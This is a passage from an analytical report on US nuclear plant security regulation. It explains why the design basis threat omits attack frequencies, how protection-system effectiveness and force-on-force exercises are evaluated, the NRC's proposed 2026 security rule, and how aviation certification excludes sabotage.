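Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) pointed out within two weeks that the two appeals courts now disagreed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has kept to its own rule. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), it held that the Navy had to address a possible terrorist attack on a development in downtown San Diego, and that the Navy had done so adequately. The 2006 ruling had a modest practical effect at Diablo Canyon. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, the local group challenged it, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed that challenge in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011).

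None of these judges ordered the NRC to calculate how often terrorists would attack. Even Thomas, the most critical of the agency, asked only for an analysis that assumes an attack and examines its consequences.

### Attackers respond to the defence

The NRC said only that it had no basis for a number. A better argument is that the number would change when the defence changed. An attacker may choose a plant because its guards are weak, whereas in accident analysis an unreliable backup pump does not make a pipe break more often. The attack frequency at one site therefore depends on the defences there and at every other site the attacker might choose.

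In an invented example, an owner has two sites. A successful attack causes a loss of 100 at site A and 80 at site B. Attacks succeed half the time at either site. An attack occurs once every ten years on average, and 90 percent of past attacks have hit A. The owner then strengthens A so that only one attack in ten succeeds there.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
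| Before the change | 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80) | 4.9 |
| A strengthened, attackers choose as before | 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80) | 1.3 |
| A strengthened, all attackers move to B | 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 | 4.0 |

An analyst relying on the historical frequencies would report that the improvement had removed almost three quarters of the risk, but it removes less than a fifth if the attackers move.

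Attackers who want to do the most damage would have good reason to switch from A to B. The change cut the expected loss from an attack on A from 50 to 10, while the expected loss at B is still 40. The two sites are equally attractive when attacks on A succeed 40 percent of the time, so spending money to lower that rate further achieves nothing against these attackers unless B improves too.

Now suppose a regulator requires both sites to limit an attack's chance of success to one in ten. The expected loss from an attack is then 10 at A and 8 at B. The regulator can say that no attack of the specified kind will cause an expected loss above 10, whichever site is attacked and however often attacks occur. A common DBT offers this kind of assurance for the sites it covers.

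Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) drew the same distinction in *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not*, a paper on dividing a budget among sites. The defender should spend where the money most reduces the expected loss if the hazard is random, but should first reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites if an attacker is looking for the worst outcome. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who does not know which targets the attacker values most. In their game model, too, protecting one place makes an attack on the others more likely.

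Complete switching is an extreme case. An insider at A usually has no access to B, and a group with a grievance against one plant may not care about another. Some attackers may give up. If everyone who would have attacked A gave up, the expected loss in the example would fall to 0.4, below the analyst's forecast of 1.3. With the same strengthened defence, the annual loss could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.0, depending on what the attackers decide.

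Attackers adapt, which is a strong reason not to apply past attack rates to a site whose defences have changed. The National Academies later made this criticism of US terrorism risk models. Analysts may still be able to estimate how attackers will respond, but they would need to model attackers' choices, and a regulator would need to trust the model enough to let a plant's defences depend on it.

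### Few attacks, and the wrong ones

Lack of data, the reason people give most often, does not fully explain why the rule gives no frequency of attack. Severe reactor accidents are also rare, but analysts can estimate how often they occur by breaking them into smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start, which happen often enough to count. An attacker's decision to strike does not break down into parts with a failure record.

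A long period without attacks provides some information about their frequency. Suppose a country has run 100 reactors for 40 years without an armed assault. If the attack rate is constant, a standard statistical rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 divided by 4,000 reactor-years, or roughly one assault per reactor every 1,300 years. If defenders would lose one fight in ten, the bound for successful assaults would be about one per reactor every 13,000 years. That figure looks good enough to compare with the NRC's goal of one core melt per reactor every 10,000 years.

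The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes a constant rate. On September 10, 2001, the same method would have given a very low rate for hijackers flying airliners into American office towers. Past failures are a good guide to how pumps will perform because new pumps fail for much the same reasons as old ones, but a new terrorist group with a new plan may have little in common with earlier groups.

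An estimated frequency also depends on which events are counted. The eleven acts of insider sabotage that Sholly cites amount to about one a year across the industry, which is enough for a crude rate. But the count does not show how many of those acts could have damaged a reactor core, and it has no bearing on an armed attack from outside. The foreign attacks that the NRC's threat staff study can show which weapons terrorists are able to use, but deriving a rate for American reactors from them would require much stronger assumptions about how similar the countries and targets are.

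Unlike earthquakes, attackers can study a plant's defences and wait for a better moment. This helps explain why regulators accept uncertain frequencies for earthquakes but none for attacks. Scarce data does not explain the difference, because it would justify wide error bars and expert judgement, which the NRC recommended in 1983 for both earthquakes and sabotage.

### Intelligence that ages and stays secret

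Governments use intelligence as well as the historical record. They may learn that a group is active or has been watching a plant, which could justify raising the estimated frequency of attack for a time. This information can go out of date within weeks, when police arrest the group or it changes its plans, while a plant's walls and guard posts last for decades and the NRC renews licences for up to 20 years at a time.

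If the rule gave a frequency of attack, each update would change how strong the defences had to be, and plants cannot rebuild their defences as often as intelligence changes. The commissioners have made major changes to the DBT only a few times since the 1970s, so operators have had years to build and train against a fairly stable threat. A government can respond to short-term warnings by ordering extra patrols, which requires no recalculation.

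Secrecy is a poor reason for having no frequency at all, because the NRC could put one in the restricted documents where it already keeps the number of attackers and the size of their bombs. Thomas made a similar point about environmental reviews. The Supreme Court had held in a case about the Navy that secrecy may change how an agency carries out a review and how much it publishes, but does not excuse the agency from doing one.

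Secrecy makes an attack frequency harder to trust. Outside engineers can check an accident estimate against published failure rates. If the evidence for an attack rate were classified, few people could check it, and most of them would work for the agencies that produced it. The secret details of a design basis threat have the same weakness, but trained teams can at least act out the attack it describes and see whether the guards stop it.

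### A number that operators cannot control

In the Oyster Creek case the NRC argued that the risk of attack depends on "political, social, and economic factors external to the NRC licensing process", as Roth quoted it. A power company cannot change a government's foreign policy or break up a terrorist cell. Its guards and barriers may deter some attackers, but it has little other influence on how many there are.

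This does not settle the matter, because a company has no control over earthquakes either, and accident regulators still use earthquake frequencies. With attacks, the difficulty is what a company could do with the number. Suppose a regulator allowed one successful attack in 100,000 years (the limit is invented). The highest acceptable chance of success for each attack would be

limit on successful attacks per year ÷ attacks per year

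Suppose the limit is one successful attack in 100,000 years. If attacks come once in 1,000 years, the guards may lose one time in 100, and if attacks come once in 10,000 years, they may lose one time in ten. If the estimate is one attack in 100,000 years, the plant meets the limit with no guards at all.

A company would therefore have a strong financial interest in a low estimate. An inspector could not catch a mistake by visiting the site, because a year without an attack is consistent with all three figures. The inspector can check the alarms, the fences and how well the guards shoot, all of which affect P(E), the probability that the defence works. Setting P(A) to 1 prevents a company from justifying a weak defence with a low estimate that no one can test.

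The best reasons for leaving out a frequency are that it would change as attackers adapted to changes in the defence, and that it could exempt a plant from defending itself. The shortage of data and the secrecy of intelligence also make a frequency less reliable, but this is a much weaker reason because regulators use unreliable numbers elsewhere.

### Is there a probability hidden in every DBT?

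Critics can object that the NRC still judges likelihood. Someone had to decide that a plant must prepare for a truck bomb of one size but not for one twice as large. The threat staff made judgements about probability when they screened weapons and chose a force size, and leaving out the numbers makes those judgements harder to examine.

The same objection applies to spending. Suppose a barrier costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 0.5 to 0.1, and a successful attack would cost $10 billion. The barrier saves an average of $4 billion per attack, so it pays for itself only if attacks come at least once every 400 years on average. A regulator who requires the barrier on grounds of cost and benefit is therefore assuming attacks are at least that frequent, even if the assumption is unstated.

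Much of this is correct, and the NRC's language supports it. In its general environmental study for licence renewals, the agency wrote that the threat of sabotage "cannot be accurately quantified". It then wrote that sabotage was "not reasonably expected", which is a rough estimate of its probability.

Choosing a design basis threat takes much less knowledge than estimating a frequency of attack. The commissioners need to decide whether a capability is plausible enough to prepare for, which they can do without knowing whether an attack will come once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000. They also make the decision once for all power reactors, so a company cannot get a lower standard by claiming that nobody would attack its plant.

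An attack may be left out of a DBT for reasons other than low probability. The NRC left out air attack, for instance, because of how it divides work with the armed forces. The NRC is also not allowed to consider cost when it sets adequate protection, so a plant's required defences cannot always be used to infer how frequent attacks would have to be for those defences to be worth their cost.

The reply justifies leaving a frequency out of the rule that operators must follow. The commissioners should still explain, at least to cleared auditors, why they set the threat at the level they did, and they could do so without estimating how often any attack will occur. A design basis threat also cannot show whether the next $10 million would save more lives at a nuclear plant, a chemical works or an airport. A government that wants to compare them has to assume how often each will be attacked.

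## How is a defence tested if no attack rate is assumed?

A regulator can test a defence without an attack frequency by assuming that the attackers in the design basis threat have arrived and checking whether the guards would stop them. Engineers calculate this from the measured performance of sensors, barriers and guards. Regulators also stage mock attacks on working plants.

### Detecting intruders in time

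A physical protection system has to detect intruders, delay them, and bring armed guards to them before they finish. Garcia's textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001) divides the work into setting objectives, designing the system and evaluating it. Vlasenko (2016) summarises Garcia's two basic measures for evaluating a system. One compares the shortest total delay along the attackers' path with the time the guards need to respond. The other is the total probability of detecting the attackers before they reach their goal.

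Either measure can mislead on its own. A thick wall does not help the guards if intruders cut through it unnoticed, and an alarm on the last door is little use if the guards are ten minutes away. Engineers therefore count detection only if it is "timely", meaning that it leaves the guards enough time to arrive. The critical detection point is the last point on a path where detection is still timely.

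The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* (2019) works through a hypothetical theft of nuclear material from a research complex. The thieves need 180 seconds to get in, take the material and escape. The guards need 90 seconds to respond: 30 to receive and check the alarm and 60 to reach their positions. The site has a 0.8 chance of detecting the thieves at the fence, 0.6 on the open ground inside it and 0.6 at the door of the reactor building. The thieves still need 108 seconds after passing through that door, so it is the last point where an alarm counts as early enough.

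The thieves avoid interruption only if they get past all three points undetected, so the probability of interruption is

P(I) = 1 − (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.968

The same delays and sensors give very different results if the guards take longer to respond. The first row below is the IAEA's case, and the other rows apply its method to longer response times.

| Guards' response time | Where detection is timely | P(I) |
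|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Fence, open ground, building door | 0.97 |
| 120 seconds | Fence, open ground | 0.92 |
| 160 seconds | Fence | 0.80 |
| 170 seconds | Nowhere | 0 |

Between the last two rows, ten extra seconds reduce P(I) from 0.8 to zero, although every sensor works as well as before. The drop would be less abrupt in reality because delays and response times vary between attacks. Some software allows for this by using a range of times instead of fixed values.

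A site also has many possible paths to a target. One IAEA diagram shows a target behind five layers of protection. The layers have two, three, two, four and three ways through them, which makes 144 paths. Software calculates P(I) for each path to find the most vulnerable one.

For each barrier, analysts assume the lowest chance of detection and the shortest delay that any method of attack could achieve, even if no single method achieves both. For example, an explosive may open a door quickly but noisily, while a hand tool is quieter but slower. Analysts would then assume an attack as fast as the explosive and as quiet as the hand tool.

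### System effectiveness

System effectiveness, P(E), also depends on whether the guards win, so engineers multiply the probability of interruption, P(I), by the probability of neutralization, P(N). *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a chapter from a Sandia training course, counts an attack as interrupted only if enough guards arrive to make the attackers stop and fight. The attackers are neutralized if they then surrender, flee, or are captured or killed.

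Suppose a site has two independent sensors, both early enough on the path, that detect an intruder with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The alarm reaches the guards with a probability of 0.95, and the guards win with a probability of 0.9. (All the numbers are invented.) Then:

- At least one sensor detects the intruder: 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98
- P(I) = 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931
- P(E) = 0.931 × 0.9 ≈ 0.84

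The attackers therefore succeed in about 16 percent of attacks, or 162 in 1,000 on average. Of those 162, the sensors miss the attackers in 20, the alarm fails to get through in 49, and the guards lose the fight in 93. The 16 percent is conditional on an attack and is not an annual risk, since the 1,000 attacks could take place over one year or a million.

Designers can still use the calculation to choose between improvements. A third independent sensor with a detection probability of 0.8 would raise P(E) only to 0.85, because the first two already miss very little. Making the alarm link 99 percent reliable would raise it to 0.87. If the two improvements cost the same, the more reliable link is the better choice, however often attacks occur.

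The result depends on the sensors being independent. The IAEA gives the example of a guard who misses a visitor's forged badge and is then less likely to notice the same forgery on a second visitor. If the second sensor in the invented example missed every intruder the first missed, it would add nothing, and P(E) would fall from 0.84 to 0.77.

A more serious problem is that attackers can affect interruption and neutralization at once. In another IAEA example, some attackers set off a bomb beside a guard post while others break through the fence. Everyone hears the explosion, so detection is almost certain. But the bomb may also kill the nearest guards, and if the survivors are more than 167 seconds away, P(I) is zero. The guards who do arrive may be too few to win.

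For this reason, an analyst should not calculate P(I) with one model and P(N) with another, then multiply them. Matter called that method "now-discredited" and used it in his course only because the proper one was impractical there. Professional analysts write a scenario detailing what each attacker does at each moment, and estimate P(E) for the whole scenario. They may have experts play it out on a map, or they may simulate it hundreds of times on a computer.

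The IAEA's project tried several of these methods on hypothetical facilities and found that they gave broadly consistent results. This is some evidence that the results do not depend on the choice of software, but methods that rely on the same assumptions about attackers can give consistent results that are wrong.

### How good are the inputs?

The calculations rely on tests of sensors, doors and guards, but the IAEA warns that there are often few such tests. Analysts commonly have only one measurement of how long it takes to break through a particular barrier. Explosives tests and large exercises are expensive to repeat, and some events, such as a violent attack by one employee on another, cannot be tested safely. Experts provide their own estimates where test data are lacking.

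The IAEA therefore suggests giving detection probabilities to only one digit, or choosing a cautious value. A P(E) of 0.84 built on such inputs is better read as "about 0.8". The second digit may help an engineer compare two designs that use the same data, but it cannot show that a site scoring 0.84 is safer than one scoring 0.82.

Each input also assumes something about the attacker. In the IAEA's illustrative data, a vibration sensor on a fence has a 50% chance of detecting an intruder with no equipment, but only a 10% chance if the intruder has hand tools. Without the DBT, an engineer would not know which figure to use.

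### Mock attacks on real plants

In a force-on-force exercise, a trained team attacks a real plant with simulated weapons. The NRC has used these exercises regularly since 1991, according to its 2013 overview, *Protecting Our Nation*. The law now requires such an inspection at each plant at least once every three years, and an inspection normally includes two exercises. After 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise run by the plant's operator.

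NRC inspectors begin by touring the site and studying where the guards are posted. They play out possible attacks on a model of the plant, then design scenarios aimed at its weak points. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command advise them.

A standing mock adversary force with the characteristics described in the DBT plays the attackers. The NRC and the nuclear industry develop the force's training together, but the NRC sets the objectives and limits of each exercise itself. During the exercise, the plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second group of guards fights the mock attackers. Electronic equipment simulates the gunfire and explosions.

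At a power plant, the attackers try to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core severely or expose the spent fuel. Destroying one pump is not enough if another can still cool the core.

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. They included 33 exercises. Bad weather led to the cancellation of two more, and a lapse in federal funding stopped a third. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives these results:

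| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The site showed that it could carry out its protective strategy | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of a target set, but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The site did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much for inspectors to judge it | 0 |

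The inspectors judge the guards against the security plan that the NRC has approved. If the guards beat the attackers by using methods that conflict with their training or that the plan did not anticipate, the NRC may call the result indeterminate. This rule is sensible because one shift's improvisation is poor evidence that another shift would win.

When an exercise reveals a significant weakness, the NRC reviews it promptly. The site adds temporary protection where necessary while it works out a lasting repair. NRC staff treat an ineffective exercise as a performance deficiency and rate its significance as green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. Poor ratings can lead to extra inspections and, in the worst cases, an order to shut the plant down.

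Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. The NRC rated the findings from all eight green, meaning "very low security significance", which requires no further regulatory action once the site has corrected the problem. This seems lenient for a test in which the attackers are trying to cause a release of radiation. There may be good reasons, such as a small fault that the site quickly repaired, but the NRC keeps the details secret, so the public cannot judge whether the ratings were right.

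### How much do the exercises prove?

Thirty of the 33 exercises, or 91 percent, were effective, but this figure is not an estimate of P(E) for American nuclear plants. The NRC chooses scenarios that exploit each site's weaknesses, which makes the exercises harder than a randomly chosen attack, although other features make them easier. The figure is also an average across many sites, while a real attacker could look for the weakest one.

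The sample is also small. Even if the 33 exercises were a random sample of identical tests, two ineffective results would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 20 percent for the true rate.

There is much less evidence about any single plant, because each normally has only two exercises every three years. Guards who would lose three fights in ten still have a 49 percent chance of winning both. To show with 95 percent confidence that its guards win at least nine times in ten, a plant would need 29 wins in a row. That would take more than 40 years, by which time the guards, their equipment and probably the DBT would have changed.

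Exercises are therefore better at finding faults than at measuring a probability. If the defenders lose even one exercise, the site may discover a blind spot or a misplaced guard post and can correct it. Winning one is much weaker evidence that no such fault exists.

The guards also know that an exercise is coming. A full inspection takes several weeks, and the plant has to provide a second group of guards for it. The exercise can show whether prepared guards can carry out their plan, but it is a poor test of how alert they would be on an ordinary night. Smaller tests can fill part of this gap. A site can check how quickly guards respond to an alarm, or whether they find a forbidden object in a search, far more often than it can run a full exercise.

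Safety rules make the fighting artificial. Participants do not expect to die, and the organisers have to assume what effect each simulated shot or explosion would have had. The IAEA recommends comparing the results with those of other methods, and notes that a real attacker may not follow the scenario used in the test.

A good result in an exercise applies only to the attackers described in the DBT. The exercise also cannot measure how many people the defences deter, because it starts after the mock attackers have decided to attack.

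Defences against insiders are especially difficult to test, even though the DBT includes insiders. The timing calculation assumes one continuous attack, but an employee can damage one piece of equipment, wait for days to see whether anyone notices, and then damage another. Other staff may also find the damage and repair it without suspecting sabotage.

The IAEA's model of this case separates noticing the damage from recognising its cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff notice tampering half the time and recognise it as deliberate in 40 percent of those cases. On each attempt, the insider has a 50 percent chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 20 percent chance of being caught. In the remaining 30 percent of cases, staff repair the damage as an ordinary fault, and the insider can try again. If the insider keeps trying, staff eventually catch them 29 percent of the time. If staff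 recognised sabotage in 80 percent of the cases they noticed, that figure would rise to 44 percent without new sensors or guards.

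## Is nuclear security moving towards risk numbers?

Nuclear security is moving towards numbers for how well a defence works and how much radiation an attack could release, but not for how often attacks will happen. The NRC's proposed security rule of June 2026 contains a dose limit but no attack frequency for reactors, although some experts have urged the agency to estimate how likely attacks are.

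### The case for estimating likelihood

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied what American nuclear plants could learn from the 2011 Fukushima accident. Their second report covered terrorism as well as accidents. Its chapter *Security Risk Assessment* (2016) argues for analysing attacks the way PRA analyses accidents, including estimating how likely an attack is.

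The committee suggested drawing an event tree for each attack, a diagram that branches wherever events could go different ways. Analysts would revise the branches and their probabilities as the guards and attackers responded to each other. They would estimate likelihoods through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities, and by consulting people with access to secret intelligence. The committee admitted that the estimates would be subjective and possibly very uncertain, and that the list of attacks would probably be incomplete. It still considered the method more rigorous and transparent than a DBT.

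The committee recommended that the NRC and the industry consider a wider range of attacks and how attackers adapt. It also wanted the NRC to sponsor a security risk assessment of spent fuel storage and have independent experts review it, partly to find out how useful such assessments are.

George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, argued at a 2014 workshop that the DBT was too restrictive. He thought a common method for safety and security would lead to more consistent decisions. This is a good argument where safety and security conflict. A locked door, for instance, may delay both an intruder and an operator hurrying to start a pump.

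The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, had already published a method that includes an attack frequency:

risk = frequency of the threat × probability that it succeeds × probability of the consequence

EPRI proposed estimating the frequency of attacks from the national record of terrorism. It reasoned that large attacks occur less than once a year in the United States because they take so much planning, and that terrorists have many other targets. If they did choose nuclear plants, EPRI expected them to attack only one of the 103 reactors then operating.

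If a large attack occurs every two years and one in 20 is aimed at a nuclear plant (both numbers are invented), the rate for each of 103 reactors is 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 103, or about one attack in 4,100 years. If only one in 200 is aimed at a nuclear plant, the rate falls to one in 41,000 years. Little evidence exists for choosing between these figures. The committee found that only 26 of the 140,000 entries in a public terrorism database referred to commercial nuclear facilities. Dividing by 103 also treats the reactors as equally likely targets, although an attacker might look for the weakest one.

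The Department of Homeland Security later supported a simpler version of EPRI's method, in which analysts assumed that an attack had occurred and so did not need to estimate its frequency. The industry used it to assess every US nuclear plant. According to the National Academies, the results showed that the most important attack scenarios differ from site to site, that complying with the DBT does not guarantee negligible risk, and that modest changes can make a plant harder to attack.

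The committee compared security risk assessment to the state of accident analysis in the early 1970s, when sceptics said nobody could estimate the likelihood of rare reactor accidents. Analysts have since made great progress in estimating those likelihoods, and the committee expected similar progress with attacks. The comparison is convincing for mapping how an attack might unfold, but weaker for estimating how often attacks will occur, because analysts have failure records for pumps and nothing equivalent for terrorists' decisions to attack.

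### What the laboratories measure

The national laboratories use the term "risk-informed" for methods that mostly quantify P(E), the probability that the security system defeats an attack, as Huning and Harrison do at Oak Ridge. Idaho National Laboratory has linked simulated attacks to models of the reactor's response, so that analysts can check whether operators would still have time to restore cooling. Both methods assume an attack, so they do not need to estimate how often one will occur.

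In 2025, Pickrell and colleagues at Sandia proposed an optional minimum P(E). This would go further by making the measure a regulatory standard, again without an attack frequency.

The proposal addresses what the industry calls the "ratcheting effect". Under current rules, a plant may not make its security plan less effective, so any defence it adds voluntarily raises the standard it has to maintain. Suppose a remotely operated gun raises a plant's P(E) from 0.85 to 0.92 (the numbers are invented). If the gun later becomes too expensive to maintain, the plant has to make up the lost protection in some other way. Companies therefore have a reason not to try new defences. With a minimum P(E) of 0.8, the plant could install the gun and later remove it.

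But the same plant could dismiss guards until its P(E) fell from 0.92 to 0.8 and still comply, even though the attackers' chance of success would rise from 8 to 20 percent. A minimum would also make compliance depend on small differences in P(E), when the test data behind it often justify only one significant digit.

Sandia's contractor RhinoCorps tried the method in June 2025 at the Monticello plant in Minnesota. It built a computer model of the site from data supplied by the owner, Xcel Energy, and simulated attacks to see how well the guards could neutralize the attackers. Pickrell and colleagues concluded from the pilot that the method was feasible. One of them works for RhinoCorps, so an independent team should repeat the exercise before the NRC relies on it.

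### The NRC's 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to remove unnecessary burdens from its reactor security rules and make them "responsive to credible risks". The NRC (2026) announced a proposed rule in response on June 23, 2026, when its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The NRC (2026) published the proposed rule three days later. The word "credible" implies a judgement about likelihood, but the agency does not attach a number to it.

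The proposal is not yet in force. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed November 23, 2026, as the publication date for the final rule. By September 1, the date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The public comment period closed on July 27.

The draft keeps the DBT as its reference. A reactor's security programme "must protect against the design basis threat of radiological sabotage", and the section on reactor security does not mention how often attacks might occur. Existing plants that comply with current rules could keep their programmes unchanged.

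One change is to replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", the phrase the NRC uses for safety. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two were functionally equivalent and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. The NRC never defined high assurance as a probability, so the new wording does not lower any numerical standard. If the phrases are equivalent, the new wording should not change what inspectors require either.

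The new dose limit is a more substantial change. Plants now have to prevent attackers from causing significant core damage or sabotaging spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent any release of radioactivity that would expose a person to more than the dose value the NRC already uses in licensing. For most plants, that value is 25 rem, about 40 times the radiation an average American receives in a year. It applies to a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for any two hours, and to a person at the outer edge of a larger zone around the plant for the whole release.

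The NRC's reason for the new goal is that some new reactor designs have no conventional core, so a rule about core damage does not suit them. The agency expects existing plants to meet the goal by continuing to prevent core damage.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stronger nuclear security, objects to this change. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warns that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that caused severe damage and a larger release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. About half the reactor core melted in that accident, but the estimated dose to anyone off the site was below 0.1 rem, so an attack with the same result would fail the current test but easily pass the new one.

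### How a plant could show that it needs no guards

The dose limit matters most for a new concept in the proposal, the "achievable target set". A target set would count as achievable only if it met three conditions:

- The attackers in the DBT are able to destroy or disable it.
- Once the attackers can no longer interfere, staff cannot prevent a release above the dose limit.
- Its loss would irreversibly lead to doses above the limit.

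A plant would first list its target sets, including any that attackers could disable by computer, and then check each one against the three conditions. The table shows these checks for a hypothetical small reactor.

| Target set | Can the attackers destroy it? | What happens next? | Achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel under thick concrete | No | The vessel stays intact | No |
| Cooling pumps | Yes | Air cools the reactor without the pumps, and doses stay below the limit | No |
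| Spent fuel pool | Yes | Staff refill the pool before the fuel overheats | No |

None of the three is achievable, but the result for the pool depends on staff refilling it. The NRC calls such help an "active measure", a term that also covers detection and armed response. The plant would still need a security programme, but could limit it to ensuring that staff could refill the pool during an attack up to the level of the DBT.

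To count on the staff, the plant would have to show that they had enough time, that conditions allowed them to work and that the attackers could not interfere. It would also need trained staff, written procedures and equipment set aside for the task. It could count the time its guards gained by delaying the attackers, but it could not assume that the guards would win.

If the designers store the spent fuel so that air alone keeps it cool, the plant has no achievable target sets and relies on no active measures. It would then be exempt from the rest of the reactor security section, including the requirement for armed responders. Other rules, such as those on cyber security, drug testing and theft of nuclear material, would still apply. A plant with even one achievable target set would have to meet the full requirements.

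This approach has an advantage over one based on attack frequency. A company could reduce its guard force by building a reactor that attackers could not use to harm the public, but not by arguing that nobody would attack.

But the proof would hold only for the attackers in the DBT. A concrete cover that withstands their explosives might not withstand twice as much. The secret details of the DBT now determine how strong a plant's guard force must be. Under the proposal, they could also determine whether a plant needs armed guards at all, so an error in the DBT could leave a site with nobody to resist a stronger attack.

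### Fewer guards and fewer exercises

The proposal would also drop the current minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Each company would work out how many it needed to defeat the DBT and record the number in its security plan. It could rely partly on the police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the NRC's advance approval.

Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at UCS, called local police "inadequate substitutes" for trained private guards. He argued that other emergencies could delay them and that they lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The draft partly addresses this objection by requiring a plant that relied on the police to have barriers strong enough to hold attackers until the police arrived, and a backup plan for when the police were unavailable. If the police needed 25 minutes to arrive, for example, the barriers would have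 to delay the attackers for more than 25 minutes after the alarm.

Lyman's point about training is harder to answer. The draft exempts police officers from the training and qualification rules for a plant's own armed responders. The company would have to offer them periodic training and include them in its performance tests, but it would run those tests less often. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year.

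The NRC justifies the cuts by the good record of existing plants. It acknowledges that new plants have no such record, and it has asked the public whether they should get the same relief. They probably should not, at least at first, because the proposal replaces detailed instructions with performance standards, and the agency therefore needs more evidence of how well a new plant's defences perform.

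The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with almost all of the savings going to the industry. That is $45 million to $52 million a year, including savings from changes to drug testing and paperwork. Across several dozen sites, the average is around $1 million per site per year or less, which suggests that the agency does not expect most existing plants to dismiss most of their guards.

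UCS says the rule is clearly meant to save reactor owners money. The NRC says it can reduce costs without weakening security. The proposal's summary of costs and benefits cannot settle the dispute, because it puts no dollar value on changes in the risk of attack. To calculate that value, the NRC would have to estimate how often attacks occur.

Owners who store spent fuel in dry casks outside the protected area of an operating reactor could also switch to rules that don't require them to defend against the DBT. The NRC again argues from consequences, reasoning that the casks are robust and that sabotage there would do much less harm than at a reactor. The National Academies had wanted a peer-reviewed assessment of both dry and wet storage, which would be a better basis for the change than a general comparison with reactors.

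The proposal would also tighten some rules. Sites with moderate amounts of weapons-usable material would have to detect a theft promptly and delay the thieves long enough for help to arrive. UCS welcomed this change because many planned small reactors would use high-assay low-enriched uranium, a more concentrated fuel than today's reactors use.

### Where safety numbers meet security

The NRC's March 2026 licensing rule, Part 53, requires designers to consider safety and security together from the start, when moving a pump or thickening a wall is cheaper than after construction. Applicants may follow either the older security rules or a more flexible set written for advanced reactors. The June proposal would offer the same choice to new applicants under the older licensing routes.

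The proposal would also use Part 53's dose values as the security limit for reactors licensed under that part. Safety and security analysts could then share calculations of how radioactivity would escape and how far it would spread, but they would treat the cause differently. Suppose losing every cooling pump would expose a neighbour to a hypothetical 5 rem. A safety analyst would also estimate how often all the pumps might fail. If the DBT gave attackers the means to destroy the pumps, a security analyst would assume they had done so and compare the 5 rem with the limit. The pumps' failure rate would be irrelevant because the damage would be deliberate.

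## Why does aviation use numbers for failures but not for sabotage?

Aviation regulators set probability limits for equipment failures because engineers can estimate how often parts fail. They exclude sabotage from that calculation and use separate rules for what a cockpit door or computer network must withstand and what a baggage scanner must detect. Nuclear regulators make a similar distinction, but aviation has no single design basis threat, because different agencies assume different attackers for different parts of the system.

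### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, grades failures by the harm they would cause. The worse the harm, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
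| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The probability is an average over the life of every aircraft of the type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours, and a catastrophic condition at the limit would have about a 6 percent chance of ever occurring in the fleet.

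The limit came from accident records. Engineers started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

Besides meeting the numerical target, the designer must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. This resembles setting the probability of attack to 1. The FAA describes its figures as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, so a design that meets them may still not satisfy the agency.

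### Where the guidance excludes sabotage

Current US guidance defines an "event" as anything that affects the safety of the aircraft. It separately defines an "external event", which covers gusts, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires. The FAA adds, "The term does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts." Analysts have to account for external events when they assess a failure, but because of this exclusion they leave bombs and hijackers out of the calculation.

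The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has parallel rules. Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, summarises the terms used under the European and American rules and says in its definition of "event" that the term "does not cover sabotage."

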